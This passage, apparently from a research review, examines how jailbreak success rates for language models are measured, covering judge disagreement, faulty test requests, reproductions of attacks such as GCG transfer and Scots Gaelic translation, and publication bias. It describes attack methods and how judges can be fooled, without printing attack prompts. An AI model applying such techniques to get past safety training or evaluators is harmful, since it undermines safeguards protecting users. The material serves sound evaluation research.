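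The number of attempts mattered too. On Vicuna, with Qwen3 as the judge, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. Rewriting could produce 25 responses across five separate searches, while DeepInception had only one response. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses, with a single search for rewriting, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Both gaps are too large to come from the choice of 50 requests. But rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its attempts, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

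The study is also limited to three small models and one set of 50 requests, and nobody repeated the full experiment to see how much the rates vary between runs. Attacks in the main table had different numbers of attempts. The researchers didn't check their Qwen3 judge against independent human labels, and Qwen3 also helped write the persuasion prompts and guide PAIR's search. This overlap may partly explain why persuasion ranked first under Qwen3, especially its 100% success rate on Vicuna, compared with 18% under the classifier. The collapse of the translation attack is much better supported, because the researchers read the responses.

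### Larger tests of judges

Beyer and colleagues compared two of the most widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and the trained version of StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 responses. These came from ten attacks on 25 models, using 300 HarmBench requests. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates throughout, as its stricter definition of success would suggest. The gap between the judges varied by up to 25% depending on the attack and up to 24% depending on the model, even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. The choice of judge can therefore change how attacks and models compare.

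The comparison has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate. Some attack runs also failed or were unfinished. Still, when two judges give opposite verdicts on a response, at least one of them must disagree with any human verdict on it.

Newer judges still disagree about which attacks worked. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of attacks that take several turns of conversation, used two recently released safety models as judges. The attack success rate differed by about 30% between the two judges on both DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

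A June 2026 test compared one trained classifier and three prompted language models with people's majority votes on 596 HarmBench responses. The classifier caught 97.4% of the real successes, and 83.5% of the responses it labeled as successes were real (its precision). The prompted models had a precision of 81% to 94% but caught only 6% to 65% of the successes. These rates imply that the classifier reported about 17% more successes than people did, while the prompted models reported fewer. The lowest count was about one success for every 15 that people found.

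The researchers then added harmless framing around harmful responses without changing the harmful text. This reversed the verdicts of the prompted models in 57% to 100% of cases, and a single refusal sentence at the start accounted for much of the effect. The classifier changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time, although an automated search with access to its internal workings fooled it on 21 of 30 responses. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases and found the harmful content still there in every one.

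These figures seem hard to reconcile with GPT-4's 92% agreement with experts in the 100-response test. Judges differ in their instructions and underlying models, and test samples differ in how many responses are borderline. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested a simple text-matching rule that looks only at how a response begins. On the HarmBench responses, 45% of which were successes, the rule had an F1 score of 0.74. F1 combines precision with the share of successes caught, and a perfect judge scores 1. Counting every response as a success would have scored 0.62, only 0.12 lower than the rule. A judge's accuracy in one paper is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another paper's attack.

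Using several judges gives some protection against error, and Beyer and colleagues recommend it. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which nearly all its judges agreed and were consistently wrong, which can happen when judges have learned similar patterns.

### A separate checklist for each request

Huang and colleagues designed *GuidedBench* to reduce the judge's discretion. Each request has a checklist, with 4.3 items on average, and the judge only decides whether each item appears in the response. A response that contains some of the items gets partial credit.

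They tested the method on responses that had failed in recognisable ways. The table shows how often each judge wrongly counted them as successes.

| Kind of failed response | Keyword rule | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | GuidedBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then refuses | 7.7% | 30.8% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Gives only general advice | 35.8% | 13.3% | 24.6% | 9.1% |
| Restates the request | 87.6% | 63.6% | 16.5% | 5.2% |
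| Garbled text | 74.2% | 36.3% | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| Misunderstands the request | 72.7% | 22.2% | 38.8% | 7.1% |

For attacks that need no access to a model's internals, the keyword rule's ranking was almost the reverse of GuidedBench's. A language model sorted the responses into these kinds of failure, and a few of the responses did contain some harmful information. The table also doesn't measure missed successes. An answer describing a workable method that isn't on the checklist would get little or no credit. Huang and colleagues reply that the checklists cover what is essential to the harmful goal, and six safety experts reviewed the checklists.

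The paper's main claim is that checklists reduce disagreement between judges by 76% to 88%. The researchers had three language models score the same responses under each scheme, then measured the variance of the models' scores. The 76% and 88% figures come from comparisons with separate parts of StrongREJECT's score. Compared with the complete scores of StrongREJECT, HarmBench and PAIR, the reduction is 82% to 83%.

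Some of that reduction comes from partial credit. If one of three judges disagrees with the others on a yes-or-no verdict, the variance is 0.22. If the disagreement is about a single item on a four-item checklist, the variance is 0.014, 16 times smaller. Judges may also agree more often when they use a checklist, but the variance alone can't show how much more.

As a human check, two experts labelled 700 responses and agreed with each other 93.4% of the time. Labels from DeepSeek-V3, the model that produced the paper's main results, matched one expert's 97.1% of the time and the other's 94.9%. GPT-4o's labels matched less often, at 92.5% and 88.5%. With a checklist, a good language model can match an expert's labels about as often as a second expert does.

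### Requests that aren't clearly harmful

Even a perfect judge would produce a misleading success rate if the requests were faulty. Chu and colleagues concluded that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the highest success rate for political activities, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's ban. But only one of their ten requests on the subject clearly broke the policy, and Chouldechova and colleagues call the conclusion misleading. One request for campaign materials didn't use the word "political", and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request.

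Other categories had similar problems. A request about adult content asked how creators manage their online presence, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the requests without any attack.

If 20 of 100 requests are harmless and the model always answers them, an attack that succeeds on a quarter of the other 80 will have a reported success rate of 40% instead of 25%. Testing the requests without the attack first would reveal the problem, because the model would still answer 20 of them.

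Unanswerable requests lower the measured success rate, because a strict judge will record a failure on them however strong the attack is. The StrongREJECT paper cites a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model presumably doesn't have, and another for a cancer diagnosis based on symptoms that the user never lists.

Huang and colleagues reviewed about 18,000 responses to requests from six existing test sets and found further faults. Some requests were too vague to have a definite answer, and others only looked malicious. For example, a question that has the same useful and innocent answer with or without the word "illegally" doesn't test whether the model will help with a crime. They started with 1,823 requests and ended with 200, most of which they had rewritten.

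Developers also prohibit different content. Questions about drugs that are legal in some countries may break one company's rules and not another's, so a model can appear less safe because its developer has a more permissive policy. Beyer and colleagues recommend restricting test sets to content that most or all developers prohibit. This makes comparisons fairer but leaves out newer or disputed harms.

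### The case for imperfect judges

Beyer and colleagues also present a reply to these criticisms. Language is ambiguous, and no written rule will settle every borderline response, so researchers may be wrong to expect a score as objective as those used in image recognition. On this view, the field's current approach is sensible because its definitions of success have become stricter and more precise, and newer judges come closer to human judgment than keyword rules did. Automated judges are also the only practical way to score millions of responses.

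The reply is persuasive about borderline cases, where even experts disagree. It doesn't excuse the largest errors in these studies, such as counting a translated request as a harmful answer, because any expert would easily spot those. Stricter judging also makes newer success rates hard to compare with older ones. A 2026 attack with a 40% success rate may be more effective than a 2023 attack with 90%, and nobody can tell without scoring both sets of responses in the same way.

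Beyer and colleagues ask researchers to check about 100 responses by hand whenever they introduce a new attack or defence. That is enough to reveal a judge that fails badly on the new responses, but not to establish a very low false positive rate. For best-of-K rates, they recommend that researchers look through the responses for false successes wherever possible. With 100 requests, researchers would start by checking at most 100 winning responses. If one is useless, they can move on to the next response that the judge passed for that request. To find successes that the judge missed, they need to check a separate sample of the responses it rejected.

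## Reproduction and replication of published attacks

Other teams have tried to repeat published jailbreak experiments, and what they could learn depended on what they changed. A reproduction reruns a study with the same method and settings to check whether it gives the same number. A replication tests the study's claim with new requests, models or scoring, and the claim can fail this test even when the original number reproduces well.

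### Texts that transfer between models

A well-known claim about GCG is that its attacks transfer between models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues reported that texts found by attacking two small Vicuna models also worked on models not used in the search, with success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4. To their knowledge, nobody had shown reliable transfer across such a wide range of models before.

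In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search with three groups of source models from the original paper and found three texts for each group. The texts worked on GPT-3.5, as Zou and colleagues had reported, but had little effect on GPT-4. Meade and colleagues then tried them on 13 downloadable models and measured how much each text raised the success rate over plain requests alone. The average increase was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained all three to prefer safe answers, using ratings or comparisons of responses. The texts worked better on some models without that training, such as Guanaco 7B. Texts found on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa.

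Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the original numbers, some of which they reproduced. But the claim of reliable transfer covered more models than the evidence did. Zou and colleagues' own results included one clear failure, a success rate of 2.1% on Claude 2.

The replication has limits too. It used only 25 requests, cut responses off at 64 tokens and relied mainly on a different judge from the original. It also ran only three searches per group, which is few for a method whose results vary so much. When the team searched on both Llama 2 models together, two of the three texts produced no harmful responses even from those two models. More searches might find a text that transfers well, which Meade and colleagues don't rule out. They conclude only that GCG doesn't find such texts reliably.

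### The Scots Gaelic attack

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested whether translation alone could get harmful requests past GPT-4's safety training. The researchers translated all 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to a dated snapshot of GPT-4 at temperature 0, and translated the responses back into English. People then labelled each response as a success, a refusal or unclear. The table shows English and the four languages with the least training data.

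| Language of the request | Success | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The paper's abstract leads with a 79% success rate, which counts a request as a success if the attack worked in at least one of these four languages.

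Sampling error is not a serious problem here. The Scots Gaelic figure corresponds to 224 successes in 520, with a confidence interval of about 39% to 47%. Human labeling also avoided the worst errors of a keyword rule, because annotators marked a response as unclear if GPT-4 only translated the request back into English or misunderstood it.

The paper's weakness is its standard for success, which a response met if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one action that would bring the user closer to it. The paper doesn't report how many people applied this rule or how often they agreed. One response it prints as a success answers a request for a tool to get around government censorship by explaining that a VPN does this. Another begins to answer a request for bomb-making instructions, but the printed text breaks off during a vague first step about finding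 materials.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* tried to recover the rest of that answer by sending the same Scots Gaelic text to the same version of GPT-4 at temperature 0. The responses still varied, so the paper prints three of them in full. All three open much like the original and continue as a generic project plan, with advice to gather materials, put the parts together and test the result. None contains useful information about explosives. An older version of GPT-4 gave similar answers. The paper reports a similar impression of several other attacks.

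This was a close check of one request, and it produced no new success rate to compare with 43%. The three full responses might have passed the original rule, since they stay on topic and seem to encourage the project. A complete rerun could therefore have reproduced the 43% without answering the criticism. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how often GPT-4 complied with a request in Scots Gaelic, but much weaker evidence of how often it gave dangerous help. However, one example can't show how many of the other 223 successes were equally empty. Yong and colleagues had already noticed that the translated responses were less detailed than those from a role-play attack in English.

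Later tests of translation attacks differ too much from the original study to show whether its results replicate. Nguyen and colleagues used the same four languages and found almost no successes under their StrongREJECT-style judge, but they tested three small models and say they weren't trying to reproduce the original scores.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models with harmful requests translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and reviewed the responses by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. The requests came from a collection that Deng and colleagues had used in 2023, when they reported a rate of 83.49% for Kiswahili on a version of GPT-3.5. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the drop to better safeguards.

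That is plausible, but the newer study used different models and labellers, and it kept only 47 of the collection's 314 requests. The selection probably favoured the attack, since the researchers chose requests that survived machine translation especially well. The comparison still can't show whether companies have since fixed the weakness or the old figure was too high. The newer models weren't safe in general, since multi-turn English conversations in the same study drew harmful responses 52.7% to 83.6% of the time, depending on the model.

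### Thirty-seven attacks under one scoring scheme

StrongREJECT also tested 37 attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using its 313 requests. It scored the responses from 0 to 1 with its own prompted judge.

Most of the attacks did poorly. Only two of the 37 averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o, and only four did on Llama 3.1. The most effective were PAIR and attacks based on persuasion, all of which use a second language model. Two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 but not on the two newer models, and the researchers suspect that developers had trained those models to resist the attack.

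The models were still easy to break for anyone willing to try every attack. When the researchers counted only the highest-scoring attack for each request, the average scores rose to between 0.95 and 0.99. Models can therefore be very vulnerable even if most published attacks are weak.

According to the paper, these scores are usually much lower than the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks. One explanation is that the inventors of attacks exaggerate, which the researchers think is common. But their test also used newer models, different requests and a graded scale. The scale alone can produce a large gap. If every response to an attack scored 0.6, a paper that counted anything above 0.5 as a success would report 100%, while the StrongREJECT average would be 0.6. The results are a good guide to which attacks worked on these three models, but they can't show how much any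 particular paper overstated its rate.

### Attacks that make a model less capable

An attack has to make the model willing to answer while leaving it able to answer well. The empty answers led the researchers to suspect that many attacks increase willingness but reduce ability. An ordinary jailbreak test can't show this, because a bad response may come from unwillingness or inability, so they designed two experiments in which willingness should play no part.

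In one experiment, the researchers applied the 37 attacks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it to stop refusing. Dolphin would answer the plain requests anyway, so any loss of quality should come from the attack. In the other experiment, they applied the attacks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test and sent them to GPT-4o.

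They then compared both results with how often the three safety-trained models responded without the usual refusal phrases. Attacks that did well on this measure tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's score on the knowledge test. An attack could therefore have a very high success rate under a keyword rule but produce little that was useful to the attacker.

Measuring willingness by keywords weakens the evidence somewhat, because a model that misreads an unusual encoding may produce nonsense that contains no refusal and be counted as willing. Part of the pattern may therefore come from models that misread the prompt rather than from models that complied but answered badly. The attacks that used a second model still obtained detailed answers, so the loss of ability also isn't inevitable.

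### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

The largest reproduction of jailbreak results is probably *Jailbreak Foundry*, in which Fang and colleagues had AI agents rebuild 30 attacks from 26 papers. One agent read the paper and wrote a plan, another turned the plan into code, and a third checked the code against the plan line by line and returned it for correction. The agents also consulted the original code for the 22 attacks that had it. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average.

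The system then ran each attack in the original paper's setting. When a paper reported several settings, the team chose the one in its main results table with the most recent GPT model. They kept the original test set, target model and judge where feasible. When the original judge was unavailable or impractical, they replaced it with GPT-4o, including in three cases where people had done the scoring.

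The published success rates averaged 84.0% and the rebuilt ones 84.3%, a mean gap of +0.26 percentage points. Fourteen attacks did better than published, fourteen did worse and two matched exactly. Because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, a mean near zero is weak evidence about any single attack. The paper reports an average gap of 5.7 points, ignoring direction, but three of its printed gaps don't match the rates beside them, and recalculating from those rates gives 5.9. Eighteen attacks came within five points of the published figure, and six differed from it by more than ten.

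| Attack | Published rate | Rebuilt rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

Chance could explain much of the usual gap between the rebuilt and published rates. More than half of the rebuilt rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be in tests of 50 requests. At success rates like these, two faithful runs on separate samples of 50 would differ by about five points on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that most of these published rates result from the methods the papers describe.

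Reproducing a published success rate does not show that the responses were harmful. The team kept the original judges where it could, so if a lenient judge had inflated a rate by ten points, the reproduced rate would probably be ten points too high as well. Rerunning the Scots Gaelic attack under its original scoring rule would have had the same limitation.

The near-zero mean also depends on a one-sided repair step. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published rate, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix the code. The system kept the new version if it did at least as well as the old one. Six attacks went through this step, and their average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without the repairs, the mean for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points.

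The team did not give similar scrutiny to the four attacks that scored more than ten points above their published rates. It attributes SATA-MLM's gain partly to better retries, so the rebuilt attack seems to be an improved version of the original. Looking harder at shortfalls makes sense for people building a library of working attacks, since a bug is more likely to break an attack than to strengthen it, but it makes the mean a poor test of whether published rates tend to be too high.

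The choice of papers could also affect the results. The team considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and only attacks that target text models and need no access to their internals. Many more than 26 papers would meet these criteria, so the criteria alone don't explain why the team picked these 26 or whether any attacks were left out because they failed badly. If the worst failures were left out, the gaps would look smaller than they should.

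A shortfall also doesn't prove that the original number was wrong, because the result depends on how the attack is rebuilt. When Fang and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the plans with a different one, the success rate of an attack called GTA fell from 100% to 46%. For five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the agents worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when they also had the original code, compared with 77.0% in the papers. Across all 30 attacks, the eight without usable code averaged 4.5 points below their published rates, while the other 22 averaged 2.0 points above. Details missing from the papers are one likely reason for the difference.

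### The same attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues used these rebuilt attacks to compare ten models, with AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the only judge. This comparison is closer to a replication, since most of the original papers had made their claims about other models or used other judges. Twenty of the attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models, so many of them work beyond their original setting.

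The results varied greatly between models. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.5% on GPT-4o, but 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI. TAP, which had reached 86% on GPT-4o in the reproduction, never succeeded on GPT-5.1. Half of the attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, but one, Mousetrap, succeeded 82% of the time. The JAIL-CON-CIT attack succeeded 100% of the time on Qwen3-14B, 94% on GPT-5.1 and 0% on GPT-OSS-120B, so testing it on only one of these models could give a misleading estimate of how well it works on the others.

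This experiment's rankings of attacks are less reliable because the team ran each attack with the settings from its own paper, which gave some attacks far more attempts than others. The team did this to keep the attacks faithful to the originals.

### Whether the code runs

Repeating an experiment usually starts with the original code. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu and colleagues tested the code behind 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks, 12 of them about jailbreaks. The others covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and false statements by models. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each paper's example scripts within four hours, and the study recorded the better result.

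| Result | All 31 papers | 12 jailbreak papers |
|---|---|---|
| Public code repository | 27 (87%) | 9 (75%) |
| Example scripts ran, with repairs if needed | 21 (68%) | 8 (67%) |
| Example scripts ran without changes | 12 (39%) | 4 (33%) |

The most common obstacles were mismatched versions of software libraries and file paths that existed only on the original researchers' computers. Even when the scripts worked, setting them up and running them took about two hours on average.

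The study's later figure of 61% of repositories needing modification overstates the problem because it includes seven papers with no code to test and three whose scripts never ran. Of the 21 papers whose scripts eventually ran, nine needed repairs. Missing code was the main cause of failure among the jailbreak papers, since eight of their nine public repositories eventually worked.

These results are for benchmarks, which are made for other people to use, so papers that introduce attacks or defences probably do worse. In a comparison group of 382 papers on the same three subjects, most of them about jailbreaks, only 44% had a public repository. Even a script that runs may give a different success rate from the one in the paper, and Chu and colleagues didn't compare the rates.

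Repairs can also introduce differences. Six of the 27 repositories had problems because OpenAI's software library had changed how programs call its models. One of the two testers rewrote the calls for the new version, while the other added code that made the old calls work. Both approaches succeeded, but readers of a paper that named only its benchmark would not know about either repair. The study does not measure how much such repairs change success rates.

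### Why independent tests are rare

Independent tests like these are few compared with the hundreds of papers that report attacks, partly because the target models don't stay available. Once a company withdraws an old commercial model, outsiders can't repeat experiments on it. Attacks that use other models as helpers have the same problem. For one of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, the original code relied on a helper model from a provider that was no longer available, so the system used GPT-4o mini instead.

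A company may also block an attack after publication, which makes a failed replication hard to interpret. Yong and colleagues tried several older attacks on GPT-4 for comparison. Hiding the request in a text encoding worked 0.19% of the time, and telling the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase worked 2.5% of the time. Both had been among the most successful attacks in an earlier study, and the team suggested that OpenAI might have added protection against them. Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their own results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they couldn't know whether OpenAI had patched the models, or what filters and hidden instructions surrounded them. Downloadable models avoid both problems, but they are often less important targets.

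Some researchers withhold their successful prompts. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026), a study of attacks that learn by trial and error, omits them to limit misuse and reports only overall results. Other teams then have to repeat the search, which may find better or worse prompts.

Publishing all attack prompts and model responses can also spread harmful information. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 responses to attacks in JailbreakBench's public files, including 940 marked as successful, with no content warning. To reduce this risk, the StrongREJECT team chose requests that a person with a search engine could answer fully within an hour, so researchers can publish a model's responses without revealing much. The attack prompts are harder to share safely, because anyone can reuse them for more dangerous requests.

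Exact repetition is also slow. As Beyer and colleagues point out, mishandled spaces and similar mistakes cause no error message, so someone has to check each model and each program by hand. Researchers also test different subsets of requests, so the next team must rerun every earlier attack to make a fair comparison. Agents like those in *Jailbreak Foundry* could greatly reduce this work, but that system doesn't yet handle attacks such as GCG that need access to a model's internals.

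The people who do this work get little academic credit for it. Chu and colleagues argue that peer review and citation counts reward new findings but not the quality of the code behind them. Early-career researchers are often the most affected, since they spend the most time repairing other people's programs and have the least influence over what the field rewards. The citation data partly support this argument. Code quality and maintenance had no significant relation to citations, while the standing of a paper's most prominent author correlated strongly with them (0.71). But benchmarks whose code ran without changes gained citations faster than those with no accessible code, so working code may bring some credit.

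## Publication incentives and the pressure for higher numbers

Academic incentives may also affect which success rates get published. Researchers need publications to get jobs and funding, and conferences reportedly favour new attacks with higher success rates than earlier ones. Researchers also choose their own requests, number of attempts, settings and judge, so they can pick a combination that makes their attack look strong. If an attack still does badly, they may never write it up. If all of this is true, published rates will be too high on average even if every researcher reports results honestly.

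Experiments show that researchers' choices can greatly change an attack's success rate. The evidence that reviewers favour novelty is rougher. Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers favour higher success rates, or how many failed attacks go unpublished.

### What reviewers reward

The IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026, a leading security conference, asks for "novel research contributions" in its call for papers and lists "Novel attacks on ML systems" among its topics. But it also invites measurement studies and papers that organise existing knowledge. The call describes only what the organisers hope to receive.

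*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) compares papers submitted to ICLR for 2022 and 2023 that reviewers scored very high or very low for novelty. The conference accepted 88 of 100 papers with high scores for technical novelty and one of 100 with low scores. For novelty of the empirical findings, the counts were 95 and one.

These figures exaggerate the importance of novelty because they leave out the papers in the middle. The papers' reviewers also gave the novelty scores, and a reviewer who liked a paper for some other reason may have scored its novelty generously too. The sample covers machine learning in general.

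No comparable figure exists for the effect of a high attack success rate on acceptance. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) compared accepted and rejected ICLR submissions on 146 topics from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, the acceptance rate for one topic was up to eight times the rate for another. Luck must explain some of that difference, since the ratio compares the extremes of 146 topics. Still, similar data could probably show whether jailbreak papers with higher success rates are accepted more often than those with lower ones.

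Conferences can also accept a paper that has no new attack. The 2026 security symposium accepted the survey by Mia and colleagues. The committee's published reasons were that the survey organises the work on attacks and defences, introduces a framework for evaluating them, and tests a representative set of existing ones.

### Room for choice

Researchers' freedom to choose scoring methods and attack settings is the best-documented part of the argument. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three models, and the average success rate was 68.3% under a keyword rule, 26.8% under a language model with StrongREJECT's instructions and 20.0% under a trained classifier. A team that wanted a high number could have gained more than 40 percentage points by picking the keyword rule. Changing an attack's settings can also raise its success rate. Maple and colleagues cite an attack that disguises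 requests as computer code, whose success rate on Claude 2 rose from 24% to 74% when its inventors switched programming languages.

These experiments show how much a rate can change, but not that anyone changed it on purpose. Researchers may also use keyword rules and small test sets because they save time and money. The researchers who devised the code attack published both of its figures.

A count of how often researchers' choices favour their own method would be better evidence. Jailbreak research has individual cases of unfair comparison, such as the one between 392 responses and a single response, but no such count. There is one for machine learning research that tries to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard software does. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that 79% of the claims to have beaten the standard methods in that field relied on a weak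 version of those methods.

An unfair comparison can exaggerate an attack's lead over other attacks even when its reported success rate is accurate. Most attack papers compare a new attack with a few older ones, and the researchers have much more reason to tune their own attack carefully than to tune the others. The literature therefore reports many failed attacks, but they are usually attacks that other researchers developed.

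### Attacks that fail

Publication bias is the distortion that results when some findings are more likely to be published than others. No one appears to have measured it directly in jailbreak research, so the argument that it affects the field relies on analogy with other fields.

The closest comparison is again research on fluid flow. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only bad ones. Some methods that had worked on one equation did worse on others, and some results didn't reproduce even under nearly identical conditions.

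Some psychology journals accept registered reports, which means they review a study's plan and agree to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* puts the share of positive results at 96% in ordinary psychology papers and 44% in registered reports. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas.

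Jailbreak research could be worse than either field. Many attacks take only hours to test, so a team can drop one that fails and try another the same day. Negative results about jailbreaks do get published, though. Meade and colleagues found that adversarial texts rarely transferred between models, and the StrongREJECT team found that most of 37 attacks did poorly. Both teams tested other people's claims. Pal's study of five cities is more unusual because it reports no clear effect for its own hypothesis. A paper whose main finding is that the team's own new attack didn't work would be more unusual still.

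Few venues would publish a paper reporting negative results. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) found one online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning, which had been fairly inactive in recent years, and a workshop called *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* at NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference.

A common check for publication bias is whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies got published only when chance inflated their results. In jailbreak research, this check would be hard to interpret because researchers tend to use small test sets for attacks that need a lot of computation, and those attacks may really be stronger. Comparing accepted with rejected submissions would avoid this problem but miss attacks that nobody wrote up.

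### An example of selection by luck

Suppose the best-known attack succeeds on 50% of requests, and a group invents a new one that is exactly as good. The group tests it on 50 requests and writes a paper only if the success rate is 60% or more, meaning at least 30 successes. If X is the number of successes, the chance of that is

P(X ≥ 30) = [C(50, 30) + C(50, 31) + … + C(50, 50)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.101

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 50 requests succeed. So about one test in ten passes.

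Suppose ten groups do this independently, each with its own useless improvement and its own sample of requests. The chance that at least one of them publishes a paper is 1 − (1 − 0.101)¹⁰, or about 66%. The average success rate in the published papers is about 62%, because every published result is at least 60% and a few are higher. Readers see an apparent 12-point gain over the old attack even though no one has cheated.

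A single group that tests ten equally good configurations and reports the best result benefits from the same luck. This happens somewhat less often if the group uses the same 50 requests each time, because the results then tend to rise and fall together.

Larger test sets make this kind of luck much rarer.

| Requests per test | Chance that one test reaches 60% | Chance that at least one of ten does |
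|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 66% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 25% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 400 | less than 0.01% | less than 0.1% |

The table assumes that the threshold for publication stays at 60%. If any improvement on 50% were enough for publication, nearly half of all tests would pass, regardless of size. The published average would then be about 56% for tests with 50 requests and 52% for tests with 400.

The example is a worst case in one respect, because none of the new attacks is better than the old one. If the new attack's true rate were 60%, more than half of the tests would pass the same bar, and the published average would be about 65%, five points too high instead of 12. An attack with a true rate of 90% would nearly always pass, so selection would hardly affect its average. Selection therefore distorts claims of small improvements the most.

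If luck had inflated the published success rates, independent reruns should produce lower ones. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues found no such drop, although one of 12 points would have been obvious. Their rebuilt attacks came within two points of the published rates on average, even without the repairs that favoured higher results.

But this is a weak test for selection. The published rates averaged 84%, and the further a true rate is above the level needed for publication, the less selection can inflate it. The team also reused the original test sets where it could, so if a paper's 50 requests happened to be easy, they were just as easy in the rerun. The reruns are evidence against large inflation from lucky runs, but not from lucky choices of requests, and they don't cover attacks that nobody published.

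### Papers on defences

A paper that proposes a defence needs a low attack success rate, and the easiest way to get one is to test the defence with weak attacks. By symmetry with the example above, if a useless defence leaves the rate at 50% and results are published only when a test on 50 requests shows 40% or less, the published rates would average about 38%. Testing on more requests would fix that bias, but it wouldn't help if the attacks were never likely to work.

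Such a test often uses a fixed set of prompts that broke some other model. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff makes this criticism of tests of guardrails, the filters around a chatbot. The prompts weren't designed to get past the guardrail, so it blocks most of them and looks strong. An adaptive test tries new prompts on the protected system and adjusts them after each failure. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a large public competition in attacking language models, and describes joint research with people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in which adaptive attacks broke every defence they tried. Schulhoff also sells AI security courses and testing services, so the post's broader verdict on the industry calls for some caution.

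The choice of judge can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe the extreme case of a defence that runs the judge internally and blocks any response the judge would classify as harmful. Its measured attack success rate is zero by definition, although the judge may be missing a good deal of harmful text.

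Research on image classifiers had the same problem earlier. An adversarial image is one altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Many published defences against such images failed as soon as someone attacked them properly. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR. Seven relied mostly on confusing the usual method of searching for adversarial images, and attacks adapted to them broke six completely and the other partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences whose inventors had tried to test them against adapted attacks. Rando and colleagues say that even the simplified problem of resisting tiny changes to an image remains largely unsolved. They cite three papers from 2024 that found the same overconfidence in early tests of language model defences.

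Researchers are probably more likely to correct exaggerated claims about defences than about attacks. They can publish an attack paper if they break a well-known defence, so they have a reason to try. They have less to gain from showing that a published attack is weaker than claimed.

### Are more attack papers useful?

The best-known complaint about the pursuit of higher numbers is *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay presented at ICLR in 2025 by Rando, who also writes attack papers. Rando compares jailbreaking to the ImageNet contest, in which teams competed for years to raise their accuracy on one collection of images. Rando argues that the first jailbreak papers taught the field something because they showed that refusal training was fragile and that programs could find attacks automatically, but that too many later ones take a model already known to be vulnerable and report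 a success rate perhaps five points higher with a variant of a known method. The most common example is a new fictional scenario for a role-play attack.

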